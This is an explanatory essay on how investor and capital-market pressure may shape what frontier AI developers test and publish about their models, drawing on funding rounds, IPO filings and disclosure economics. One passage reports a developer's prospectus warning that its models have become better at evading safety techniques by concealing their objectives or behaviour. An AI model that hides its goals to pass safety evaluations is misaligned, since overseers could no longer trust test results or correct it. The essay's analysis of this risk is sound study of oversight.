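# Capital market pressure and the distortion of AI capability and safety evaluations

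## What AI companies test, what they publish and who funds them

Frontier AI developers, such as OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and the Chinese company DeepSeek, build the most capable general-purpose AI models. They test their models before release, and outsiders get much of their knowledge of what a model can do and how dangerous it might be from these tests, called evaluations. The developer usually chooses the tests, pays for them and writes up the results. It also needs very large sums of money, often from investors who can read those write-ups before deciding what the company is worth. Capital market pressure is the influence this need for money might have on the tests and on what the developer publishes about them.

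### Two kinds of test

A capability evaluation measures what a model can do. In a test of software repair, for example, the tester gives the model the code of a real program and a description of a bug, and the model edits the code to fix it. The tester then runs a set of checks that the model never saw, and the model has solved the task if they pass. The score is the percentage of bugs solved, out of several hundred. SWE-bench, one of the best-known tests of this kind, takes its bugs from open-source Python projects. Many customers buy a model to write software, so they have a reason to look at the score.

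A safety evaluation measures whether a model could cause serious harm, behaves badly, or has safeguards that hold. *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems*, by the British government's AI Security Institute, describes one such test. The tester hides a "flag" inside a target computer system and gives the model the tools to operate a computer. The model has to break into the system to get the flag, and a program can score the test because the model either finds the flag or doesn't. A model that captures flags in difficult systems might help a criminal attack a real one, but the institute found that performance varied greatly between areas of hacking, and it advises against making strong claims from automated tests alone. It also has experts probe the model by hand, which testers call red teaming, and runs experiments that compare people who have the model's help with people who have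 only ordinary tools such as internet search.

Tests of capability and tests of danger overlap. Someone who can break into a computer can also find the security flaws that need patching, so a developer could use the same hacking score to sell a model to security teams or to warn about misuse. It is therefore too simple to say that investors want high capability scores and low danger scores.

Developers run many of these tests themselves. Third-party evaluators, such as the AI Security Institute and the American non-profit METR, run others under tight deadlines. The institute's lightest round of automated tests takes a few days, or one to two weeks with quality checks and a report. Its deepest round takes several weeks. The institute wrote before February 2025 that the science of testing was too young for an outside tester to certify that a model is safe.

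### How hard the tester tries

A score depends on the model and on how hard the tester works to get a good performance out of it. This work is called elicitation. The tester can reword the instructions, adjust settings such as "temperature" (which controls how varied the model's answers are), train the model further on the type of task being tested, or bypass the safeguards that make it refuse. The tester can also build software around the model, called scaffolding, which might give it internet access or query it many times and process the answers.

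If testers do too little of this, a model looks weaker than it would be in the hands of a determined attacker. They can also get too high a score if they refine their prompts on the same tasks that they later use for the official score, so the institute keeps its practice tasks separate from its test tasks. Nobody has a reliable way to tell how close a given test came to the model's ceiling. The institute conceded that it had "a long way to go" before it could claim to be near that ceiling.

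A team may fail to draw out a model's full capabilities in a test, and so get a reassuring score, because it ran out of time or because it would rather not know the answer. Outsiders can't tell these cases apart, so it is hard to infer motives from the result.

### Launch posts, leaderboards and system cards

Results reach the public in several ways. The launch post announces a model on the day of its release and typically includes a table comparing its capability scores with those of rival models. A leaderboard, usually run by someone other than the developer, publicly ranks models by their scores on a shared test or by the votes of users who compare answers. The system card, which some companies call a model card or model report, is a long document that the developer publishes with the model, giving test results and the reasons for release. Most of the safety results are in the system card,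 which has far fewer readers than the launch post.

*Audit Cards* (Staufer, Reuel and colleagues, 2025) scored 20 evaluation reports from 2023 to 2025 on how much they disclosed about the way the tests were done. Some reports were by developers and others by outside testers. Each received 0 (no information), 1 or 2 (a comprehensive account) on nine items, and the overall average was 0.86. Reports scored highest on the limitations of the tests (1.30) and what the testers evaluated (1.25), and much lower on the testers' access and resources (0.35). They scored lowest (0.15) on the item covering how the testers were chosen and who paid them. Seventeen of the 20 reports, including those from METR and the AI Security Institute, had no information on that item.

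These scores measure only how much a report discloses, and a company could run excellent tests but describe them badly. The sample also stops in early 2025, so newer system cards may do better. Staufer and colleagues also write that developers have a "vested interest" in favourable results, and cite research on how companies in other industries have gamed their audits. This is a reason for suspicion, but they did not measure whether any AI company had acted on that interest.

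### From a result to a safeguard

Some test results call for specific safeguards under a developer's published policy, known as a safety framework. OpenAI's is called the Preparedness Framework, and the company's Astra model is an example of how it works in practice.

On 18 August 2026, OpenAI disclosed in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* preliminary evidence that Astra, then unreleased, might meet the framework's "Critical" threshold for cybersecurity. Two weeks later, after gathering more evidence and running more evaluations, the company announced in *Path to Astra* that it now believed the model did meet the threshold. This meant that, with the right tools and access, Astra could find unknown security flaws and work out how to exploit them across many well-protected systems, without a person guiding each step. Astra was the first OpenAI model to receive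 this designation, which meant stronger safeguards under the framework. Those safeguards cost money, and Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, put the computing overhead of the company's new monitoring at about 20%.

OpenAI set the threshold, ran the tests and judged the results. In August it was also rewriting the framework. The AI Security Institute's stricter long-term aim is to define in advance which evaluation results would count as crossing a threshold. Without such a definition, much depends on what the company "believes" after seeing the results.

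Still, OpenAI announced the expensive answer in this case. The policy may have worked as written. Or the company may have thought that the announcement would make customers and governments trust it more, or that such a capable model would impress investors. The announcement is consistent with all of these explanations. Nearly every case of this kind presents the same difficulty, because there is often a record of what a company did but seldom of why.

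### Four financial positions

AI developers depend on investors in different ways. Google DeepMind is a division of Alphabet, a listed company. It competes for a share of Alphabet's budget and does not need to pitch to outside investors. Alphabet's shareholders judge it along with search advertising and the group's other products. A disappointing model may barely move Alphabet's share price, or may move it a lot if shareholders see AI as the group's future. Elon Musk's xAI is in a similar position inside the rocket company SpaceX, which listed in June 2026.

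OpenAI is a private company that raises money in rounds. In each round, the company and a group of investors agree on what the whole company is worth, and the investors buy new shares at that valuation. OpenAI's *Scaling AI for everyone* (2026) announced $110 billion in new investment in February, with $50 billion from Amazon and $30 billion each from SoftBank and Nvidia. The agreed valuation was $730 billion before the new cash ("pre-money") and $840 billion after it, so the investors bought about 13% of the company. At half the pre-money valuation, the same cash would have bought about 23%, leaving the existing owners with a much smaller share. The valuation therefore matters a lot to the existing owners, who might care about anything that shifts it, including test results.

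Investors and the company also renegotiate the price within months. By November OpenAI had reportedly raised a further $11 billion at a valuation of $1.25 trillion (Deutscher, 2026, *OpenAI reportedly raises $11B in new funding at $1.25T valuation*). Amazon and Nvidia are suppliers as well as investors, and both signed deals with OpenAI alongside the February investment, so they may have reasons to invest beyond the return on their shares. Investors in a private round can also ask for information that the public never sees.

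A company can raise private money while preparing for an initial public offering (IPO), its first sale of shares to the general public, and OpenAI is doing both. It announced a confidential filing in June 2026, and its president, Greg Brockman, expects it to be ready for the IPO in 2027. Kitson (2026), in *OpenAI expects to be ready for an IPO in 2027*, reported that it was hurrying to close a private funding round before its rival Anthropic went public.

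Anthropic has already gone public. It disclosed a confidential filing on 1 June 2026, filed publicly on 26 October and began trading on 19 November. CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* reports that the company raised $81.3 billion, the most ever raised in an IPO. The shares opened at $111.50, against an offer price of $83. Anthropic has no parent company whose other businesses could cushion a bad result.

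In the fourth position, a company's owner funds it. DeepSeek was the clearest case. Liang Wenfeng launched it in 2023 with money from his own hedge fund, High-Flyer, according to Griessel (2026), in *Who Owns DeepSeek, The Chinese AI Company?*. That arrangement ended in June 2026, when DeepSeek closed its first outside funding round, worth about $7.4 billion according to Li (2026), in *Inside DeepSeek's US$7.4 billion funding raise*. The internet company Tencent and the battery maker CATL contributed the most to a second round. Liang kept control, with a 99% stake in the firm that manages the investors' partnership, according to 刘 (2026), in *DeepSeek千亿融资落地*. The same article cites market reports of a listing in 2027.

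DeepSeek is funded by its owner rather than by outside investors. In the survey by Staufer and colleagues, its January 2025 report on the R1 model averaged 0.22 out of 2. That tied for the lowest score with a 2023 report from Mistral, a French company funded by venture capital investors. Two reports are very little evidence, but a company without outside investors evidently does not always give a full account of its tests.

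### What a company must tell investors

Before a company can sell shares to the American public in an initial public offering (IPO), it must file a registration statement with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the US securities regulator. American companies generally use Form S-1. Its main part is the prospectus, which describes the company's business, its accounts and the risks to both. A company may first submit a confidential draft, so that the SEC can review it before competitors see the public version. In the notice of its October filing, Anthropic (2026) said it would offer shares only through a prospectus and could not sell any until the registration took effect.

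Lawyers who draft a prospectus, or later reports to shareholders, repeatedly ask whether a fact is material, meaning that a reasonable investor would consider it important in deciding whether to buy or sell. If a safety evaluation revealed a flaw that would delay a company's main product by six months, an investor would almost certainly want to know. A one-point drop on a mathematics test is probably immaterial. Many evaluation results fall between these, and the company and its lawyers are the first to judge whether they are material.

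### Borrowing from drug trials

Drug companies also test their own products, and researchers have studied for decades how that affects what gets published. Suppose the sponsor of a clinical trial, meaning the company or institution that starts the trial and takes responsibility for it, is testing a new pill for high blood pressure. The sponsor could, for example, measure patients' blood pressure after six weeks or after twelve, count strokes, or ask patients how they feel. If the pill does nothing and the sponsor tracks 20 independent measures, each with a 5% chance of showing a benefit by luck, the chance that at least one shows a benefit is about 64% (1 − 0.95²⁰).

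The remedy is to name one measure, the primary outcome, in advance as the main test of the drug. The sponsor enters it in a public registry of studies, such as ClinicalTrials.gov, ideally before the trial begins. Readers can then check whether the published paper reports the same measure, and whether any results appeared at all. A regulator, such as the Food and Drug Administration in the United States, reviews the evidence and decides whether the sponsor may sell the drug.

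The AI developer corresponds to the sponsor of a drug trial, and its system card roughly matches the published trial report, but the comparison is weaker in other respects. AI has no established registry of evaluations, developers are mostly free to choose their headline measure after seeing the scores, and American law does not require a regulator's approval before a company releases a model. A developer can also retrain a model after a bad result and test it again, which is harder to do with a drug.

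These facts leave open whether dependence on investors changes which tests a company runs, which results it publishes and how safe its models appear, and in which direction. Investors could encourage more thorough testing, since those who fear lawsuits or a public disaster have good reason to pay more for a company that looks hard for faults and admits them.

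## How investor expectations reach evaluation decisions

Investors don't run evaluations, so any influence they have on test results comes through managers, who decide when to release a model, how much staff and computing time to spend on testing it, and which scores to put in the launch post. Suppose a company tells investors in March that a new model will double the company's revenue by December. Its managers now have a reason to release the model early enough to meet that target, and the release date limits how long the evaluation team can work. The team might get two weeks instead of the six it wanted, even though nobody asked for a better score.

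Outsiders know roughly how much money AI companies raise and at what price, and they can measure how share prices move when a model comes out. They see very little of how managers set dates and budgets. Financial figures can show how strong the incentives are, but managers may respond to the same incentive in different ways.

### Funding rounds and the computing bill

In a private round, the company negotiates its price with a few large investors, and the price can change quickly. Anthropic's valuation rose from $380 billion in February 2026 to $965 billion in May, when it raised $65 billion, according to SAN's *Going public puts Anthropic's safety mission under new pressure*. Investors in the May round got about 7% of the company, less than half of what the same money would have bought in February.

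Test scores can explain only part of a jump like that. Anthropic's annualised revenue (its recent revenue scaled up to a full year) had reached $47 billion, up from $10 billion a year earlier. Flattering benchmark results probably matter less to private investors, who can ask for the accounts and try the model themselves, than to someone with no other information.

Anthropic needs so much money mainly because of computing. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, put its computing commitments at roughly $800 billion and expects it to need more. Before its stock market listing, the company had raised $141 billion, of which it still had $131 billion. Revenue in the third quarter of 2026 was $16.8 billion, so the commitments equal about twelve years of revenue at that rate. Such contracts usually run for years, and Anthropic's revenue has been growing quickly. But the company owes its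 suppliers whether or not its latest model sells, so it has to keep revenue growing, sell more shares or borrow.

The company is not short of cash today, though. Mowshowitz puts its cash flow for the first half of 2026 at positive $3.9 billion. The filing also shows an enormous loss, but he attributes $80 billion of it to notes that convert into shares. These notes became more valuable as the company's value rose, and the accounts record that increase as a loss. The company could afford to hold a model back for a few weeks of extra testing, and the pressure on it comes from what it has promised to pay later.

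### Staff who own shares

The people who run evaluations often own part of the company. Staff at a private company can usually sell their shares only when the company arranges a sale, at a price close to that of the latest funding round. At a listed company they can sell at the market price, subject to limits. *'An important barometer for investors' AI appetite'* (Dina, 2026) reported that Anthropic's staff could sell 10% of their shares on the first day of trading.

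The sums are large enough to matter to an individual. CBS News reported a high of $114.99 and a price of around $95 by mid-afternoon. A hypothetical employee with 100,000 shares, who could sell 10,000 that day, would have received about $1.15 million at the high and about $950,000 by mid-afternoon. Each $10 move in the price would also change the value of the other 90,000 shares by $900,000.

Owning company shares gives evaluators a financial reason to hope that a model looks good. It also gives them a reason to find problems early, since a scandal six months after release would lower the value of any shares they still hold. A rule that makes staff wait before selling probably strengthens that second motive. Outsiders don't know whether either motive has affected any evaluation.

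### Listed parents and part-owners

Investors who buy shares in Alphabet, Google DeepMind's parent, also get a stake in a rival developer, because Google owns about 14% of Anthropic. That stake was worth about $210 billion at Anthropic's listing price. Amazon owns nearly 15% of Anthropic. Alphabet's shares rose 4.1% and Amazon's 2.4% before the market opened on the day of the listing, according to Dina, although the wider market was also up that morning.

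A strong result for Anthropic's Claude models can therefore hurt Alphabet as a competitor and help it as a shareholder. That makes Alphabet's share price a poor guide to what investors think of any one evaluation. Alphabet's stake may also reduce the pressure on Google DeepMind, since Alphabet gains something even when its own model comes second to Claude.

SpaceX, which owns xAI, raised $75 billion in its June 2026 listing, and its shares rose 20% on their debut (Wheatley, *After raising record $75B in IPO, Elon Musk's SpaceX pops 20%*, 2026). Four days after trading began, it was the world's fifth-largest company by market value (ABC News, *SpaceX stock has soared above its IPO price. Here's why*, 2026). Professional investors disagreed widely about its value. Morningstar, an investment research firm, valued the company at $780 billion, less than half of what SpaceX was asking (Tech Times,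 *SpaceX IPO Opens at $135 on Nasdaq*, 2026).

When estimates of a company's value differ by a factor of two, a good story about AI might move the share price a lot, though much of the disagreement here is about rockets and satellites. Tech Times also reported that index funds had to buy SpaceX shares within ten trading days. These funds copy a published list of companies, so they buy the shares regardless of how xAI's latest model scored. A company with many such shareholders has fewer owners who react to evaluations.

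### Stock market listings

Anthropic's listing shows how much money can depend on a few weeks of investor opinion. *Anthropic sets IPO range valuing it at up to $1.4 trillion* (Nolan, 2026) reported that the company set a price range of $70 to $78 a share on 10 November. AI shares were falling at the time, and some people had suggested a value of $2 trillion only weeks earlier. On 18 November Anthropic set the final price at $83, above the range, which valued the company at $1.5 trillion, according to *Anthropic prices its IPO at $83 per share* (Scripps News, 2026).

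Anthropic (2026) stated in its pricing notice that it was selling about 956 million shares and that existing shareholders were selling another 24 million. Each extra dollar in the share price was therefore worth about $956 million to the company before fees, and the difference between $70 and $83 came to $12.4 billion. Stan (2026) reported in *Anthropic shares close 17% above IPO price* that the shares closed at just over $97 on the first day.

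The listing also brought in different investors. Anthropic set aside up to 20% of the shares on offer for members of the public, according to *Anthropic begins trading on Nasdaq in record-breaking IPO* (Revell, 2026). These investors are more likely to see a headline score, or a news story about a model that misbehaved, than to read a system card.

Stock analysts now publish forecasts for Anthropic. Dina counted five "buy" ratings with an average price target of about $116. Some investors were already worried because quarter-over-quarter revenue growth had slowed from 144% in the second quarter to 47% in the third. In June, before Anthropic listed, SAN predicted that analysts could call the company slow and "too safe" if OpenAI released a stronger model, and that investors would complain on the quarterly calls. Anthropic has been public for only about two weeks.

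OpenAI was valued at $852 billion when it filed for an IPO in June, according to CBS News' *OpenAI says it filed confidential IPO*. It had not yet decided when to list, Wehner (2026) reported in *OpenAI signals potential stock market debut while weighing private-company advantages*. The listing is now planned for 2027. Strong results before then could raise its price, and Anthropic's example suggests how much each dollar might be worth. But OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said in November that demand for AI shares far exceeded supply. He has an obvious interest in saying so. If he is right, OpenAI has less need to exaggerate its results, because investors would want the shares anyway.

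### How markets react to AI results

In February 2023 Google published an advertisement in which Bard, its first chatbot, gave a wrong answer about the James Webb Space Telescope. Alphabet's shares fell by nearly 8% on the day journalists reported the mistake, which took about $100 billion off the company's value. Microsoft had presented its own AI search engine the day before, so investors may have been reacting to the competition as much as to the error. Either way, Alphabet's managers learned that a chatbot's public mistake could coincide with a large fall in the share price. They could respond by testing more before a launch or by showing the public less.

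On 27 January 2025 Nvidia, the main supplier of AI chips, lost 17% of its value, or nearly $600 billion, the largest one-day loss of any company up to then. The cause was DeepSeek's R1 model, which came close to OpenAI's best public model on mathematics and coding tests and seemed to have cost far less to train. Investors feared that developers would need fewer chips. DeepSeek had published R1 and its scores a week earlier, but the shares fell only once its app had become popular in the United States, which suggests that publicity mattered along with the results. The R1 report was among the least informative in the survey by Staufer and colleagues, so investors evidently didn't wait for a full account of how DeepSeek had run its tests.

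People remember these days because they were extreme, so an event study gives a fairer picture. The researcher collects the dates of many similar events, measures how prices moved around each date, and compares the average movement with how prices would normally have moved.

Borri, Liu and Tsyvinski (2026), in *The Cross-Section of Stock Returns and AI Exposure*, measured how closely each company's share price follows growth in the use of AI models. In the five days around a release by OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta or DeepSeek, the shares that follow this growth most closely beat those that follow it least by 1.7%. Adjusting for standard explanations of share returns, such as company size and recent momentum, reduced the gap to 0.9%, which was significant only at the 10% level. Prices moved less around 36 releases by other developers. The gap also persisted in weeks without a major release,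 at about 0.34% a week, so a good part of it is unrelated to launch news.

In *OpenAI's technological announcements*, Chou, Chen and He found a similar pattern in Taiwan, where shares that investors associate with AI outperformed those of otherwise similar companies after announcements by OpenAI. The difference grew over longer periods.

Government bonds seem to move as well, even though a US Treasury bond is not a stake in any AI company. In *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?*, Andrews and Farboodi (2026) looked at bond yields, the annual return a buyer gets at the current price, around 30 release dates between November 2022 and December 2025. Yields on some long-term bonds fell by more than 0.1 percentage points on average and stayed lower for about six weeks. The falls were concentrated around releases that led users of Metaculus, a forecasting website, to expect general AI sooner.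 Andrews and Farboodi can't tell which economic explanation is right, but they conclude that investors take the possibility of a transformed economy seriously.

Björkegren's *Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI* (2025) complicates this. It examines 47 releases, including 23 "open-weight" models, which anyone can download and modify. Bond yields fell by about 0.1 points around the typical closed release and rose by about the same amount around the typical open one. Taken together, the releases had roughly no effect. Bonds did not move meaningfully more when a model had a higher rating on a popular leaderboard or was closer to the best model of its day. Whether the Metaculus forecast had moved made no difference either, which is hard to reconcile with the later results of Andrews and Farboodi.

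Björkegren's result on ratings bears most directly on evaluations. If traders respond to a model's release and not to how well it scores, a developer gains little by raising the score another two points. But bond traders are very different from the investors who buy shares in AI developers, and Björkegren found his results for technology shares too noisy to draw much from. None of the four studies isolates the effect of test scores, because the public gets the model, its price, its new features and its scores all at once on launch day. Nor do they isolate the effect of safety results, so they don't show how much an alarming system card would cost a developer.

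Investor expectations may also reach evaluation decisions through revenue, as a small price move in October 2026 suggests. When Anthropic's third-quarter revenue came out, prediction market prices implied a fall of about 4% in the company's value, according to Mowshowitz. He thinks growth had slowed partly because people disliked several Claude models in practice, while OpenAI's Astra impressed them. Customers who use a model every day find out whether it deserves its scores, so a developer that inflates them may lose revenue a few months later. That risk discourages exaggeration, but it is weakest as a deterrent just before a funding round or a listing, because the company may sell its shares before revenue falls.

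### What Anthropic told its investors

Anthropic's October prospectus is the most detailed account an AI developer has given investors of what could go wrong. *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026) reports that about 94 of the prospectus's roughly 300 pages describe risks. *Anthropic's IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI's risks to investors* (Chakravorti, 2026) puts the share at about 30% of the text.

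Anthropic wrote in its SEC filing that sufficiently advanced AI could "pose catastrophic or existential risks to humanity" without proper safeguards. It admitted that its own safeguards "are incomplete" and that people had already got around them. It also wrote that its most capable models could give "meaningful assistance" to people trying to make chemical or biological weapons (ABC News, *Anthropic's SEC filing devotes 90 pages to risk*, 2026).

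Anthropic wrote that its models had become better at getting around some safety techniques, including by concealing their objectives or behaviour. It warned that its ability to measure their alignment, meaning how far they do what their developers intend, "may decline as a result". A future Claude model might do well on a safety evaluation because it is safe or because it has learned to hide problems, and the company may find it harder to tell which.

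Nolan also quotes Anthropic as saying that its models do more and more of its research, including its safety research. The company warned that misaligned models could undermine that work. Mowshowitz identifies AI that improves AI as the core of the business plan, and says Anthropic claims it will lose to its rivals if it doesn't achieve this. Anthropic disclosed both this plan and the risk in the same document. The plan that is supposed to make investors rich could therefore also make the safety tests less reliable.

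How much credit the filing deserves for candour is debatable. Lawyers put risks into a prospectus partly because disclosing a risk makes it harder to sue the company for hiding it. CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks* cites Jay Ritter, a scholar of stock market listings, who noted that long lists of risks are common in these documents. Mowshowitz thinks that Anthropic plays down the danger "quite a lot" in the filing, along with its willingness to make real sacrifices for safety, to sound like a normal company. Chakravorti complains that the filing covers harm to shareholders but contains little about harm to everyone else. Still, the warning about measuring alignment is more specific than boilerplate about "evolving technology".

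It is hard to say how the warnings affected investors. They bought the shares at a price above the range, so the warnings did not deter them. Earlier talk of a $2 trillion valuation had faded by the time the company set its range, but shares in other AI companies had also fallen, so the warnings may not have been the reason. Many buyers had also heard these warnings from Anthropic for years.

The prospectus describes a voting structure that protects Anthropic's leaders from shareholders. Most of the detail comes from *Anthropic's dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*, which Fortune published in October 2026. The Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees may not directly hold Anthropic stock, elects a majority of the board. On almost everything else, one special share carries 50.1% of the vote, and the seven co-founders hold it through a company of their own.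 Their control ends when the number of co-founders in that company has been below three for 90 days. Mowshowitz adds that the founders and employees together can overrule the trust, which he sees as serving good governance more than AI safety.

Suppose the safety team wants another month to test a model, and shareholders are furious about the delay. They can't vote the founders out, but they can sell, and a lower share price would make it more expensive for Anthropic to raise money and reduce the value of its staff's shares. The structure removes the threat of dismissal but not the need for capital. If shareholders instead wanted more safety testing or fuller publication of the results, the founders could ignore them just as easily.

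### Which way the pressure pushes

High capability scores help a developer attract customers and capital, and alarming scores might too. When Anthropic tells investors that its "most capable models" could help someone build a weapon, it is describing a danger, but a reader may also infer that the models are very powerful. A developer might therefore have less to fear from publishing such a result than it seems, and might even be tempted to overstate it. This guess about investors is plausible, but nobody has properly tested it.

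A reputation for safety could be valuable because companies may prefer to buy from a developer they trust. SAN suggested that a high price for Anthropic's shares would be a sign that the market rewards safety. Anthropic listed at $1.5 trillion, compared with a reported $1.25 trillion for OpenAI in the same month. But Anthropic's revenue was also growing rapidly, and the public had few other ways to invest directly in a frontier developer, so the price doesn't show how much investors valued its reputation for safety.

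Anthropic's commitments may also cost it money. It is a public benefit corporation, so it must balance shareholders' interests with a stated public purpose. Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* (2026) suggested that some investors might pay less for the stock because of this. Anthropic also refused to let the US military use its models for mass domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons. The Pentagon then designated the company a supply-chain risk, and Anthropic warned in its prospectus that the dispute could lead customers to delay or avoid buying its products.

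The same concern about cost may limit how much a developer will do for safety on its own. As Mowshowitz reads the filing, Anthropic will let outside evaluators work inside the company, but it won't slow its most advanced development unless the rest of the industry slows down too. An investor worried about losing ground to OpenAI would be comfortable with that, and so might someone who sincerely believes that pausing alone would only hand the lead to a less careful company.

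Incidents give developers a reason to find faults before release. Anthropic warned investors that the insurance industry might be unable to cover a catastrophe caused by AI, in which case shareholders could bear much of the loss. For that reason alone, careful investors would want thorough tests, though they might be less keen on publishing the results. Anthropic also told investors that its public statements about the risks of AI "may be used against us in litigation", which gives a company a reason to say little about what its tests find.

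## Why a company may stay silent about a bad result

A developer that gets a bad result on a safety evaluation can usually leave it out of the system card. But in 1981 two economists showed that, under certain conditions, a company gains nothing by hiding bad news, because buyers assume the worst about whatever it leaves out. Later economists dropped these conditions one at a time to find out when a company does gain by staying silent. Their models describe ordinary sellers and listed companies, and some fit AI developers much better than others.

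### The unravelling argument

*The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality* (Grossman, 1981) describes a seller of boxed apples. A box can hold up to 100 apples, and only the seller knows how many are in it. The seller can't lie, but can print the exact number on the label, something vaguer such as "at least three", or nothing.

A seller with 100 apples will say so, because that gets the best price. Buyers then know that an unlabelled box holds 99 at most, so a seller with 99 apples does better by labelling the box too. The same reasoning applies to 98 apples, then 97, and so on, until "only the worst possible seller would say nothing". Vague labels don't help the seller either. If a seller promises at least six apples, buyers conclude that the box holds exactly six, since a seller with seven would have said seven.

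Economists call this unravelling. Milgrom (1981), in *Good News and Bad News*, got the same result for a salesman who can conceal any of several pieces of data about a product but can't misreport them. The buyer responds with "extreme skepticism", so the salesman's best strategy is to disclose everything.

The argument also applies to safety results. Suppose each company's result lies between 0 (the worst) and 1 (the best), with every value equally likely, and investors value a company at its expected result. If nobody published, investors would value every company at 0.5, so the companies with results above 0.5 would publish. The remaining companies would then average 0.25, so those above 0.25 would publish too. After ten rounds, investors would value a silent company at less than 0.001.

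All this holds only if buyers can check the seller's claims at no cost, publication is free, and buyers know that the seller has the information and draw the right conclusion from silence. The models also usually assume that managers care only about the current price, as Smith notes in *Disclosure and Financial Markets Lecture 8*.

Outsiders usually can't check a safety result by rerunning the evaluation. They would need the same model, perhaps with its safeguards removed, and the same tools and skill at drawing out the model's capabilities. Readers also don't all agree on which results are bad, since a high hacking score can be a selling point or a warning. If the developer leaves the score out, readers can't tell whether the model did too well or too badly, so they don't know which bad result to assume.

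Milgrom also considered a buyer who can take in only a few of the salesman's facts. The salesman then reports the most favourable ones, and the buyer assumes the rest are no better than the worst of those. A launch post with room for ten scores is similar. A reader who knows the company ran 50 tests can allow for the selection, but most readers don't know how many it ran.

### When publishing has a cost

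In 1983 the accounting scholar Robert Verrecchia added a fixed cost of disclosure to the argument. Smith's lecture notes give a simple version of his model. A company publishes only if doing so raises its value by more than the cost, c. Companies with results below some threshold T stay silent. If results are uniformly distributed from 0 to 1, the silent companies average T/2. A company exactly at the threshold gets the same value from publishing (T − c) as from silence (T/2), so T = 2c.

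If publishing costs 0.1, every company with a result below 0.2 stays silent, and investors value each one at 0.1. Silence no longer proves that a company has the worst possible result, because some silent companies have results that are merely poor. If the cost reaches 0.5, no company publishes its result.

An AI developer faces several such costs. Publishing takes staff time, and Anthropic told investors that plaintiffs might use its statements about risk against it. The result may also be "proprietary", which Dye defines in *Proprietary and Nonproprietary Disclosures* as information whose disclosure reduces the present value of the company's cash flows. Smith explains that much depends on what the news means for competitors. Rivals may hold back if a good result shows that the company has pulled ahead, which gives it good reason to publish. But the company has a reason to keep quiet if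 the result shows rivals that they could profit too, because they may then expand. Publishing a new elicitation technique that doubled a model's score could easily lead rivals to expand, because they could copy the technique.

In Verrecchia's model, the cost of disclosure is the same whatever the result, and Smith says the model is often criticized for this. The assumption is a serious problem for safety evaluations, where the worst results may have the highest disclosure cost. A developer risks little by publishing the finding that its model can't help anyone make a pathogen, but if the model can help, a full account of the test might itself help an attacker. A fixed cost would then understate the temptation to withhold the worst results. But a company can usually publish its conclusion without the dangerous details, so this risk is a stronger reason to leave out details than to publish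 nothing.

Whether a company discloses a result also depends on the quality of the test. *Discretionary Disclosure* (Richardson, 2001) describes a later finding by Verrecchia that companies disclose more when their information is more precise, because withholding precise information hurts them more. Many safety evaluations are imprecise. If a test is a poor measure of real danger, sensible investors won't punish a company much for leaving out the result.

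### When nobody knows whether there is a result

Managers also withhold information that would cost the company almost nothing to disclose, such as earnings forecasts that would move the share price without changing what the company will earn. Dye (1985), in *Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information*, argued that they can do this because managers sometimes have no information and can't prove they have none. Investors therefore can't tell whether a silent company has a bad result or no result at all.

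The uniform example shows how well this works. Let p be the probability that a company has a safety result. A company with a result below T stays silent, and so does every company without one. The silent companies therefore fall into two groups:

- Companies with no result make up a share 1 − p of all companies. Investors know nothing about them, so they expect the average, 0.5.
- Companies hiding a result make up a share pT. Their results lie evenly between 0 and T, so they average T/2.

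Investors can't tell the groups apart, so they value every silent company at the weighted average:

[(1 − p)/2 + pT²/2] / [(1 − p) + pT]

A company whose result is exactly T must get the same value from silence as from publishing, so this average equals T. Multiplying out and collecting terms gives

pT² + 2(1 − p)T − (1 − p) = 0

The positive solution is T = [√(1 − p) − (1 − p)] / p. It looks simpler if we write s for √(1 − p). Then 1 − p is s², and p is 1 − s², or (1 − s)(1 + s). The factor 1 − s cancels, which leaves

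T = s / (1 + s)

By the same algebra, a share s of all companies stays silent, and a share 1 − s of the silent companies is withholding a result.

| Probability that a company has a result (p) | Threshold for silence (T) | Companies that stay silent | Silent companies that are hiding a result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.41 | 71% | 29% |
| 0.9 | 0.24 | 32% | 68% |
| 0.99 | 0.09 | 10% | 90% |

When only half of companies have a result, a company can hide any result below 0.41 and investors will still value it at 0.41. When 99% have one, investors value a silent company at only 0.09, because nine in ten silent companies are hiding a result. If outsiders have proof that a particular company ran the test, for example from a registry, then p is 1 for that company, even if they don't know the result. The threshold then falls to zero and the unravelling argument works again.

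This proof can make a company withhold less even if only some investors have it. *Investor Sophistication and Voluntary Disclosures*, by Dye, finds that the threshold below which a company withholds a result falls steadily as investors become more likely to know whether the company has information. In the same model, when investors have only a small chance of knowing, a slight increase in that chance lowers the company's expected selling price, because less informed bidders worry about overpaying. Once the chance is large, a further increase raises the price. A company might therefore prefer a public record to a rumour that reaches a few investors.

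Smith thinks Dye's model suits drug trials, whose results can be checked and arrive at times outsiders can't predict. For AI, the chance that a developer has a result probably varies a lot between tests. Outsiders expect a developer to run SWE-bench on a new coding model, so a missing score looks suspicious. Few of them could guess whether the developer has tested the model for a new way of deceiving its users, so it can leave out a bad result without raising much suspicion.

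The model fits AI worst where it treats p as a matter of luck, because a developer decides whether to run a test. If it expects a bad result, it can skip the test and then say truthfully that it has nothing to report. Proof that tests were run would expose a company that hides results, but it might also make the company less willing to run them.

### Whether people are suspicious enough

Even with proof that a test was run, silence hurts a company only if someone notices the missing result and thinks less of the company for it. Jin, Luca and Martin (2021), in *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?*, tested this in laboratory experiments. A sender had private information and could disclose or withhold it. A receiver then had to act on whatever the sender had disclosed.

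Senders disclosed favourable information and withheld unfavourable information. How much they withheld depended strongly on how they expected receivers to act, and on average those expectations were correct. Many receivers weren't sceptical enough about undisclosed information unless they got repeated feedback, so the senders who withheld it mostly weren't making a mistake.

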